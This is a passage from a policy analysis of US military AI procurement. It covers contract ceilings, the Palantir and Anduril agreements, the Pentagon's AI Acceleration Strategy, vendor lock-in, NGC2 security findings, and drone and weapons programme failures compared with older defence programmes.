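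Buying a large model is cheaper than building one because the developer spreads the cost of training over many customers. This argument is weaker for small, specialised programs. For example, government engineers could write software that compares a target database with public maps without training a large model. A military that buys its models also still needs experts to test them, and it has to hire them from the same small pool as the developers do.

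### How much of the money is real?

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government usually commits money only when an office places an order. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir combines 75 earlier contracts and lets the military buy the company's software at a discount for up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) explained that the agreement's $10 billion ceiling does not commit it to spending that amount.

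Anduril's agreement of March 2026 works similarly. It replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, according to the U.S. Army (2026), and covers hardware as well as Lattice, the company's software for connecting sensors, drones and weapons. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters that "there's no money attached to it" (DroneXL (2026)). The first order was for $87 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the agreement's ceiling.

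| Agreement | Ceiling | Spending made public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing, 2022 | $9 billion | About $1 billion awarded by early 2026 |
| Palantir, July 2025 | $10 billion | Army's announcement gave only the ceiling |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, July 2025 | $800 million ($200 million each) | Joint announcement gave only the ceilings |
| Anduril, March 2026 | $20 billion | First order of $87 million |
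| Eight companies for classified networks, May 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

Actual spending is hard to trace. The Bulletin found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine companies that do AI work, far less than their combined ceilings. But other transaction agreements don't appear in the main public database of government contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

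### What the Pentagon is buying

Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024 (Toh and Ayoub). Maven is now a "program of record", which means it has its own long-term funding. In August 2026 the Pentagon also gave Palantir up to $244 million of work without competing bids (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

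The four laboratories' 2025 contracts were for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. These prototypes became the basis for tools on the military's classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. If so, the laboratories do more than sell access to a finished chatbot, and they share more responsibility for how well the military's version works.

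In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Four develop AI models: OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The other four, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia, supply cloud computing or chips. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" of the companies' technology on networks for secret and more highly classified data, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still settling the details at the time of the announcement.

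Congress has had little chance to examine these agreements. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given almost no details of the terms. She asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son and a partner in an investment firm that backs Reflection. Her questions don't show that he influenced the choice, but the public can't rule that out without knowing how the Pentagon chose the companies.

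### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy created seven projects, each with one leader who has to show progress every month:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds better simulations.
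- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** aims to replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure".
- **GenAI.mil** gives staff commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

Project Grant could matter most for strategic stability, but the public text doesn't define "dynamic pressure". If it means frequent military moves that a rival can't predict, a nervous nuclear power could mistake one for preparation for an attack.

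The strategy also makes it harder for cautious officials to slow a project down. An office that refuses to share data with the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, including tests that the department added itself but not those that Congress requires.

These measures build on the buying reforms Hegseth announced in November 2025. He told defence executives that he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. He was willing to buy an "85% solution" and improve it later. That makes sense for a cheap drone or software that forecasts demand for spare parts, because troops can find the faults and the supplier can fix them. It makes much less sense for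 missile-warning software, where a single fault could be disastrous. The public strategy doesn't set a slower pace for software that could affect nuclear decisions.

The Commercial Solutions Opening is one of the preferred buying routes. Officials describe a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides or videos. Officials can choose several solutions and pay for prototypes through other transaction agreements. If a prototype succeeds, its maker can move to production without another competition. Spending through other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Only about $2.2 billion of the 2024 total was for production after a prototype, so most of this money still pays for development.

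Officials often have less information about costs when they buy products classed as commercial. A 1962 law requires some suppliers to certify their cost data when competition is too weak to keep prices down, but Congress has exempted commercial products. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has applied this exemption to licences for Maven, although the military needs features that few civilian customers would buy. They warn that suppliers can abuse the exemption. Honeywell, for example, doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after the government classified it as commercial.

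### Is China the reason for the hurry?

Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a "race" and refers to an "AI arms race", but its public text mentions only "adversaries" and never names China. Its classified annexes may be more specific. Defence Industry Europe's *Hegseth outlines new U.S. National Security Defense* reports that he named deterring China as one of four priorities in a December 2025 speech.

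Outside the department, people who want faster procurement mention China more openly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending, partly because China is rapidly producing missiles, ships and drones. It also warns that the reforms will fail if they weaken testing or if the new suppliers repeat the old ones' mistakes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that the West has "lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation. Sankar may be right about bureaucracy, but Palantir profits when the Pentagon accepts his argument.

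Officials often give reasons other than competition with China for particular contracts. When the Army announced the Anduril agreement, the general in charge of countering drones said a visit to Ukraine had confirmed the need for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). Iran had also launched more than 2,000 drones in the early days of the war, and a drone attack in Kuwait had killed six American troops. For Palantir's agreement, the Army emphasised discounts and less paperwork. Competition with China therefore explains the general demand for speed better than it explains the largest individual deals, and the Army would still need to stop drones if relations with China improved.

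### What suppliers gain from speed

Palantir's and Anduril's valuations are hard to justify unless their sales grow a great deal. In early 2026 investors valued Palantir at $324 billion and Anduril at $60 billion, about 360 and 66 times each company's revenue from defence contracts the year before. Both companies have other customers, so these ratios exaggerate how much depends on the Pentagon. Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue typically grew by 143 per cent a year and Palantir's by 54 per cent.

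A company in this position has good reason to get its software into as many units as possible before a rival does. It also has reason to describe early results generously, particularly if orders depend on a demonstration that officials expect within six months. A public failure would hurt its share price, which encourages some care, but less so when the product is secret or its faults would show up only in a major war.

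The newer firms still spend less on lobbying than the established weapons makers. Palantir spent $4.4 million in 2025 and Anduril $1.7 million, compared with $11.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent about 30 times as much as Lockheed, though some of its lobbying may have concerned its non-defence business. The Bulletin's nine companies increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade.

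People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, six months before the Army signed its agreement with the company. He had promised to give up his remaining stock and stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances. The Army also made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI. The Army says they have no role in contracts.

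One sensible reason for such appointments is that the Pentagon needs people who know how AI products work. Hegseth said that the CDAO's new chief, Cameron Stanley, and Stanley's team had come from the private sector and would attract others like them (Air University). But an adviser can help an employer without working on its contracts. An executive who persuades the Army that every brigade needs AI planning software helps every company that sells it, which may include the executive's own.

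### How vendor lock-in happens

Suppose a rival's software would save the Army $20 million a year, but moving data and retraining staff would cost $70 million. The Army would have to use the new software for three and a half years to recover the cost of switching. If officials expect to replace it sooner, they will stay with the current supplier, which can keep charging more than its rival.

The Army has added to this risk by making a few platforms central to its work. In April 2025 it cancelled a planned $10 billion software contract that many companies could have competed for. Four months later it signed the Palantir agreement (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*, 2025). A later Pentagon memo requires agencies to look for uses for Palantir's software but doesn't mention the justifications they normally need for buying without competition (Wakeman). According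 to Toh and Ayoub, two smaller suppliers, Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes drones, also depend on Palantir for important parts of their technology.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said when he announced the May 2026 agreements that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." Under Hegseth's strategy, programme managers must also insist on open connections between parts, so that another company can replace a part without the prime contractor's help.

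Having several models to choose from helps only if officials can switch between them. In September 2026 the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That would be more than six months after it labelled the company a supply chain risk (see the later section on suppliers' limits), even though officials had hurried the move. The military has eight suppliers of models and computing power, but it depends on one company for Maven, the platform that connects them. Replacing Maven would probably take much longer than replacing Anthropic's models, because many units' data connections, user settings and working habits depend on it.

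### Who decides what counts as a threat?

A company can influence a military decision without recommending one. *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) uses that term for a military's reliance on private software to select and interpret the information behind its decisions. Its main example is Palantir's software in Ukraine, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and reports from the ground. Commanders still decide what to do, but the software affects what they notice first.

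Anduril's Lattice could have the same effect. In March 2026 an Army-led task force chose it as the government's software for directing defences against drones, to help detect, track and classify them. Someone has to decide when it should label a drone a threat. Suppose 40 drones fly near an American base in Japan in one day. An officer might see three threats if the software marks only drones within 5 km that are heading for the base, but 25 if it marks every unidentified drone within 20 km.

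Either definition could be reasonable. But if a software update replaced the first with the second, reported threats would rise eightfold even though nobody had flown more drones. If a daily summary showed only the total, a commander who already feared a Chinese attack could take the increase as confirmation. Small Wars Journal recommends keeping records that let investigators reconstruct how software produced a result. The military could also require an officer to approve any change to a threat definition, and could show the date of the change beside the figures.

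A government programmer could also choose a bad definition, and officers have long argued about which units count as ready to fight. But a private supplier's definition may be part of a product that outsiders aren't allowed to inspect, and the supplier may change it for all its customers at once.

### China's suppliers

China's main weapons makers are large state-owned groups. NORINCO makes land weapons, AVIC makes aircraft, and China Electronics Technology Group makes radars and command systems. In 2015 Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy, which encourages private companies and universities to work with the armed forces. In 2025 NORINCO presented an autonomous military vehicle that used a model from DeepSeek, a private AI laboratory. China therefore also depends on commercial research, though the company that sells the finished weapon is often state-owned.

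| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main weapons makers | Private, mostly with shareholders | State-owned |
| Leading AI developers | Private | Mostly private |
| A supplier's power to refuse | It can refuse but may lose government business | Very limited in practice |
| Public information about contracts | Partial | Much less |

Chinese companies are much less able to refuse the state's demands. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private firms. This gives Beijing more control over its suppliers but doesn't make their products more reliable. An engineer who can't safely refuse an order may also find it hard to report that a system isn't ready.

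State ownership also does not remove the temptation to cheat the buyer. Li Shangfu ran the Chinese military's equipment department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. The Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking and paying bribes. A manager at a state-owned company may care less about a share price than an American executive does, but still wants a promotion and may exaggerate to get one. The Chinese system therefore gives little reason to replace private suppliers with state-owned ones.

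### The case for the newer firms

Newer defence firms often develop products with investors' money before the military orders them. Venture capitalists put about $49 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $27 billion the year before. If a product fails before the government buys it, investors bear most of the loss, whereas under a traditional cost-plus contract the government would have paid for the failed work.

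Orders under Anduril's agreement will also have fixed prices. Steckman told Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, that the aim is "to take the risk out of the government's hands and into industry". Fixed prices can do this. Boeing, a much larger company than Anduril, absorbed more than $7 billion in losses on a fixed-price deal for the KC-46 tanker aircraft. A loss of that size would be nearly eight times Anduril's defence revenue for 2025 and would leave the Army dependent on a company in trouble. Soldiers also still bear the risk that the equipment won't work, even when the supplier bears the financial risk.

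The newer firms are also used to updating software often. Parks Hughes, who manages air defence at Anduril, said rapid updates let the military change parts of a system as enemy drones change. A drone defence that waits a year for new software may be useless by then. But frequent updates make testing harder, so their value depends on whether the military can check each important change before troops rely on it.

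More competition would be good for the Pentagon too. Mergers reduced its main suppliers from more than 75 firms to five after the Cold War, and those five still receive about a third of its contract money. Palantir and Anduril have shown that outsiders can enter the market, but their broad agreements now make it easier for officials to buy from them than from other new firms. The Army says Anduril's agreement won't replace competition on future programmes. How often the Army buys the same kind of software from other companies will be a good test of that claim.

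## What do past procurement failures show?

Past failures show that American weapons programmes, including those of the new AI firms, often deliver less than their backers promise. They don't show that private AI is unusually untrustworthy. There is no public evidence that a machine-learning model's mistake caused any of the main failures, and the most expensive ones involved established weapons makers, which are private companies too.

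### The Army's battlefield network

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to put battle plans, drone operations and the positions of friendly troops on one screen. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Anduril's Lattice software, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Anduril won the contract for a prototype in 2025, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. The company said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later.

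On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". This was the "black box" warning mentioned in the first section. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, describes what Chiulli found:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance.
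- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security.

An enemy who stole one soldier's login could therefore have read far more than that soldier needed to know, and investigators might never have learned what the enemy saw. One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. These larger counts may be less serious, because automated scans often flag harmless code.

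Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That is compatible with what Chiulli wrote, since the weaknesses could have been in other companies' applications or in how the parts fitted together. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said many of the problems took only days or weeks to fix, and he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. Palantir's shares fell 7.5 per cent on the day of the story. Investors do punish bad news about security, but they heard this news only because someone had leaked the memo.

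The suppliers were at fault for delivering a system without basic controls, and the Army was at fault for letting unchecked applications onto it. Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. AI was not the cause, since software for ordering rations would need the same permissions and logs.

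Three weeks after the memo, Anduril published an article about a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system and were visibly faster than a crew using the old one. The article may well be accurate, but it doesn't address Chiulli's concern, because soldiers can't tell from how soon a gun fires whether a spy is reading the same map.

### What the Army fixed, and what it didn't

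By the summer of 2026 the Army had changed how it checked NGC2. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army's cyber command has also tested the system's defences alongside the field trials. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is an improvement on the first prototype, which could not record what its users were doing.

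These accounts come from the Army, though, and they don't include a new risk rating or information on whether users can still open data they have no need to see. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), Army testers who evaluated a trial in January and February 2026 were positive about the system but left a review of its vulnerabilities for later events. They also noted that the trial had not tested the system's communications at their limits.

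The largest trial took place in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 and involved about 10,000 soldiers. Some equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) adds that connections failed fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data that soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. They also had new drones that weren't yet connected to the system.

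General Christopher LaNeve, then acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would walk away from anything that was not "living up to what has been advertised". But the Army announced on 29 July, the day the exercise ended, that NGC2 was ready to spread to other units (U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026)). Officials had results from ten months of earlier trials, but they can't have fully analysed the results of this exercise, the biggest trial. The commander of the division that ran it called the system "functional but not optimized".

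GAO found three weeks later that the Army had no detailed schedule for fielding NGC2 after 2027 and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Equipping the first division costs more than $1 billion, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of 2032. At that price, the divisions alone would cost more than $11 billion. This estimate is rough because some divisions will need less equipment, but the Army has not published a better one. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress had considered withholding half of the programme's money until it had proof that the system worked.

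The next unit to receive the system is I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific and would probably fight in a war with China. Its divisions may be thousands of miles apart, with unreliable communications. Anduril itself calls this a "significantly harder operational problem" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

An older Army network had similar trouble under an established contractor. General Dynamics built WIN-T Increment 2, which gave soldiers a mobile internet through satellites and radios. IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reported that combat testing revealed security weaknesses in the network, which the Army had deployed to 11 brigades. The Pentagon's test office warned in 2015 that the flaws put other systems at risk because so many were connected, Fortune (2016) reported.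 The public reports gave no details, so outsiders can't tell which network was less secure. But the Army found NGC2's worst problems while NGC2 was still a prototype.

### Anduril's failed tests

In late November 2025, two news organisations published investigations of Anduril's products within a day of each other. The first, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), took its title from Anduril's own description of its work.

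In the most troubling case, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats controlled by Lattice in May 2025 when more than a dozen rejected their instructions and shut down to idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping is usually safer than sailing on without instructions, but the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore.

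A routine follow-up report included complaints by four sailors and an allegation that company representatives had misled the military (Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*). This is more serious than a complaint about faulty software because it concerns the supplier's honesty, but it is still only an allegation. The Navy has said it handled the exercise safely, and the public can't read the report to see what the company's staff told the sailors.

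Two other incidents happened in August 2025. A drone designed to intercept other drones crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. The engine of Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, was damaged on the ground before a planned test flight. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, a conservative outlet's defence of the company, attributes the engine damage to a nail. If that is right, the problem was careless ground handling and had nothing to do with AI.

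Fury's damaged engine was a poor guide to the aircraft's prospects. The Air Force ordered Fury in June 2026, along with a rival aircraft from General Atomics, and chose six other companies to compete to write the autonomy software (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September Fury had flown alongside F-35s, although Anduril was still working towards a demonstration of piloted and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

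The failures of Anduril's Altius drone are harder to excuse. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one of these winged drones over Florida, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiralled down in a separate test. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, Anduril had already described Altius as ready for battle and delivered it to Ukraine and Taiwan. The Pentagon announced another purchase of up to $50 million on the day of the Air Force demonstration, though the contract was partly for more testing and training.

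### Drones in Ukraine

Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost drones, small reconnaissance helicopters that coped badly with Russian jamming in combat. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. It delivered an improved model, the Ghost X, in December 2023.

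The improved model has also had faults. One of the drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an American exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in several climates but said it needed better power management in extreme cold.

The evidence on Altius drones in Ukraine is thinner and mixed. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claims they have destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain, which arranged a £30 million purchase for Ukraine, says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with them. Both have an interest in the drones' success, and Ukraine keeps the performance of its weapons secret. Other Western firms also had little effect on the war. A Ukrainian minister said 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

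### Is failure how products improve?

Anduril responded to these reports by saying that frequent failure is part of its method. It says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that journalists keep returning to the same isolated incidents and repeating the same factual errors (Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested in Semafor's *Anduril CEO* that established competitors were trying to "knock you down". Competitors may well have encouraged the stories, but that would not make the reports of crashes false.

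The main argument is sound for prototypes. GAO makes a similar point with an imaginary company that spends ten years and $10 billion developing a smartphone without ever showing users a prototype. By the time it finishes, its competitors have sold five generations of better phones. A firm that crashes a cheap drone in its first year can avoid falling behind in this way.

The argument is weaker when the product is already in soldiers' hands. A crash then reveals either a weakness that earlier tests should have found or a new condition that nobody thought to test. Jamming in Ukraine may have been partly a new condition, since Russian methods changed during the war, but jamming itself was foreseeable. The argument also doesn't excuse every accident. When an Anduril rocket motor exploded at a test site in Mississippi in July 2026, the company called it routine, while insiders described a slipping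 schedule (Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*). Whether an explosion is routine depends on whether engineers were exploring the motor's limits or confirming a finished design.

Anduril hasn't published the failure rate of its Altius drone, which is the figure outsiders need most. It told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments but gave no results. If the average flight lasted two hours, that would be about 1,000 flights. The drone would have failed 0.2 per cent of the time if the two crashes in Florida were the only ones, and 5 per cent of the time if there were 48 others. A rate of 0.2 per cent would be very good for a cheap drone, while at 5 per cent an officer planning to use it in battle would want spares. The public evidence fits either rate.

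### Replicator's missing thousands

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon's Replicator initiative would field multiple thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the same estimate but attributes it to a single former official. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Even if the Pentagon had fielded 900 systems and "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000, it would have reached less than half its target.

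Officials, like sellers, can exaggerate a programme's progress. In June 2025, two months before the deadline, Hegseth testified that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding multiple thousands of systems. Responsible Statecraft contrasts this statement with the shortfall. A member of Congress could easily have concluded that the drones had arrived, although Hegseth didn't say so.

The officials who set the drone target deserve most of the blame for missing it. Some suppliers may also have been slow or had unreliable products, but the available accounts don't separate those causes from late orders or a plan that was unrealistic from the start. There is no public sign that AI software was the main obstacle, and the failure was a shortage of drones rather than a dangerous malfunction.

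Replicator's defenders point out that thousands more systems were under contract by the deadline (MeriTalk) and that the programme was also meant to change how the Pentagon buys. Hicks (2026) makes part of this case in a co-written history of the programme for Harvard's Belfer Center, where she says the purpose was to "galvanize change". She is well placed to explain what officials intended but isn't an independent judge of whether it worked. The office that took over Replicator is now in charge of a far larger drone budget, which could mean that the experiment succeeded or that officials have moved on to a bigger promise.

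The shortfall could also affect an arms race. If the announcement led Chinese planners to prepare for thousands of American drones in the Pacific, they may have ordered weapons in response to a fleet that didn't exist. The United States would then have provoked a rival without gaining the drones it had promised. There is no public evidence that this happened.

### Four older programmes

Critics sometimes contrast the new firms' haste with the careful ways of traditional defence companies. The older programmes don't support that contrast very well.

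Lockheed Martin's Autonomic Logistics Information System was supposed to track parts for the F-35 fighter, plan maintenance and show mechanics whether a plane was fit to fly. Congressional auditors reported in 2020 that its electronic records of parts were often wrong or missing. The software sometimes indicated that a plane should stay on the ground when mechanics knew it was safe to fly. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds, which is the labour of 25 people if each works about 1,800 hours a year.

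Lockheed supplied poor software for ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, and the government accepted it for years without securing enough control over the code and data to fix it easily. The problems were ordinary, such as bad records and awkward design, and the software was already in daily use when the Pentagon announced a replacement in 2020. The Pentagon planned to finish the replacement by the end of 2022 but missed that date.

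The aircraft also reached the forces long before the Pentagon finished testing it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, issued its main report on the F-35 in early 2024 to inform the decision on full production. By then Lockheed had already built about 1,000 F-35s. Part of the delay came from developing a simulator that could present the plane with many threats at once, which real test ranges couldn't do. The Pentagon had good reason to wait for the simulator, but it kept buying aircraft in the meantime.

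Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel missile to replace America's land-based nuclear missiles. In September 2020 the Pentagon estimated that the programme would cost $77.7 billion. In July 2024 it raised the estimate by 81 per cent, to $140.9 billion. American law requires the Pentagon to end a programme whose costs grow this much unless it certifies that the programme is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The Pentagon certified Sentinel and added several years to its schedule.

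The silos, launch centres and cables caused more of this growth than the missile did. Officials had approved the programme without understanding how much work this infrastructure would need, so the buyer bears most of the blame. The overrun was not a safety failure, and the Pentagon discovered it before fielding any missiles. But Northrop had been the only bidder, and a government that considers a weapon essential to deterrence has little power to threaten its only supplier with cancellation. Governments could face the same problem when buying AI for nuclear warning systems.

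In 2003 the US Army began to develop **Future Combat Systems**, a family of armoured vehicles, drones and robots linked by a new network. Boeing and the technology firm SAIC managed the programme and helped to decide what it would contain. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion within three years. In 2005, nearly two years after development started, auditors told Congress that only one of more than 50 critical technologies was mature. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent about $18 billion on the programme.

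The Army asked for more than anybody knew how to build, and its contractors agreed to build it. The programme began under an other transaction agreement, as many of the Pentagon's AI projects now do. After criticism in Congress, the Army replaced the agreement with a standard contract, but the programme still failed because a new contract couldn't make up for technology that didn't exist yet.

The Army's Distributed Common Ground System was meant to let analysts search and combine intelligence from many sources. The Army directed its development and used several established contractors. In 2012 the Army's own testers found that the system had significant limitations, was not reliable enough and was vulnerable to cyberattack. Some units in Afghanistan asked for Palantir's software instead.

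When the Army planned a new version without properly considering commercial products, Palantir sued. A federal judge ruled in October 2016 that this was illegal, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. The judge didn't find that Palantir's software was better or order the Army to buy it. Palantir then competed with Raytheon for the work and won the first order in 2019. The Army's main mistake in this case was placing too much trust in its own plan and not enough in a new private supplier.

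The table sets out the cases on the public evidence.

| Case | Who erred | Was AI the cause? | When the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGC2 security | Suppliers and Army | No | In a prototype, before combat |
| WIN-T security | Supplier and Army | No | In testing, but the network reached 11 brigades |
| Drone boats | Probably supplier | Autonomy software failed; no learned model identified | In a Navy exercise |
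| Oregon fire | Not established | Not established | In a test |
| Fury engine | Not established | No, if a nail caused it | Before the planned flight |
| Altius crashes | Probably supplier | Not established | In tests, after deliveries had begun |
| Ghost in Ukraine | Supplier, at least partly | No sign of it | In combat |
| Replicator | Mainly Pentagon | No sign of it | At the deadline |
| F-35 logistics | Supplier and Pentagon | No | In daily use |
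| Sentinel costs | Mainly Pentagon | No | During development |
| Future Combat Systems | Army and suppliers | No | During development |
| DCGS-A | Mainly Army | No | In testing and in use |

### Do these cases justify distrust of private AI?

A list of failures doesn't show how often a company fails. Suppose one firm runs 2,000 tests a year and 3 per cent go wrong, while another runs 100 and 20 per cent go wrong. The first firm has 60 failures and the second has 20, even though the first is more reliable. Anduril may be like the first firm, but outsiders can't tell without its test results.

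Anduril attracts attention because it is valuable, politically connected and boastful, but its competitors have had similar accidents. In July 2025, two drone boats built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies collided during a Navy test off California after one of them stalled, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water during another Navy test. These cases suggest that problems like the stopped boats in May are not peculiar to Anduril, but they give no reason to think autonomous boats are more dependable.

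The public record can also leave out failures. The public learned of the NGC2 memo only because somebody leaked it, and secret programmes may have had worse failures. Anduril posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing, captioned "developmental learnings". This was refreshingly open, but a company can publish a harmless crash and keep a more worrying one to itself.

One of the few available success rates comes from an NGC2 trial in late 2025, when the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). That 85 per cent rate doesn't show how serious the two failures were. A missed objective might mean that a map loaded slowly or that an enemy could read it. The division's commander said that one piece of software had not been due until January, so the figure partly reflects the timing of the trial.

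The cases can't show that private suppliers are worse than public ones either, because private companies build nearly all American weapons. Lockheed, Northrop, Boeing and General Dynamics answer to shareholders, as Palantir does. A fair test would need similar systems built by government engineers, but few exist. The government ran the target database that mislabelled the Iranian school, and the Army directed the work on DCGS-A, which still failed. These examples are too few to show that governments do worse, but they give no reason to expect governments to do better.

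The comparison with older firms doesn't answer the critics' doubts about suppliers' promises. If established contractors also oversell and miss deadlines, the Pentagon should distrust both groups' promises. The Altius crashes, Future Combat Systems and perhaps the sailors' complaint support the premise that suppliers exaggerate, and Replicator and Sentinel show that officials do too. A buyer should therefore want evidence from somebody who doesn't gain when a programme goes ahead, which excludes many people in uniform as well as the company's sales staff.

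But a buyer can distrust a supplier's promise and still have reason to trust the finished product. The Army was right not to accept the first NGC2 prototype as secure. A year later it had better grounds for confidence, and a good independent test could strengthen them. The critics would be right only if failures persisted after repair and testing, and the newer cases are too recent to show whether they do. Sentinel's overrun emerged more than three years after officials approved development, and the Army took six years to give up on the main part of Future Combat Systems. NGC2 is little more than a year past its first contract, so the new firms' failures may look cheap and early partly because there hasn't been time for expensive, late ones.

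These cases give mixed support to the premise that the buyer's checks are weak. Army staff found the flaws in NGC2, wrote about them bluntly and forced changes. Testers also identified the problems in DCGS-A and WIN-T. In several cases, officials kept buying despite the warnings. Stronger tests would do little to prevent this unless a bad result could also stop the purchase.

These cases provide the least evidence about the AI models themselves. People notice at once when a drone crashes or a boat stops. A targeting model that mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a missile launcher would appear to work, and its users might not learn of the mistake until they had fired. None of these cases includes a proven model error, which could mean that such errors are rare or that they are harder to notice than physical failures such as the fire in Oregon. A chatbot's misidentification of a Chinese ship's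 cargo, which almost went unnoticed, suggests that such errors do occur.

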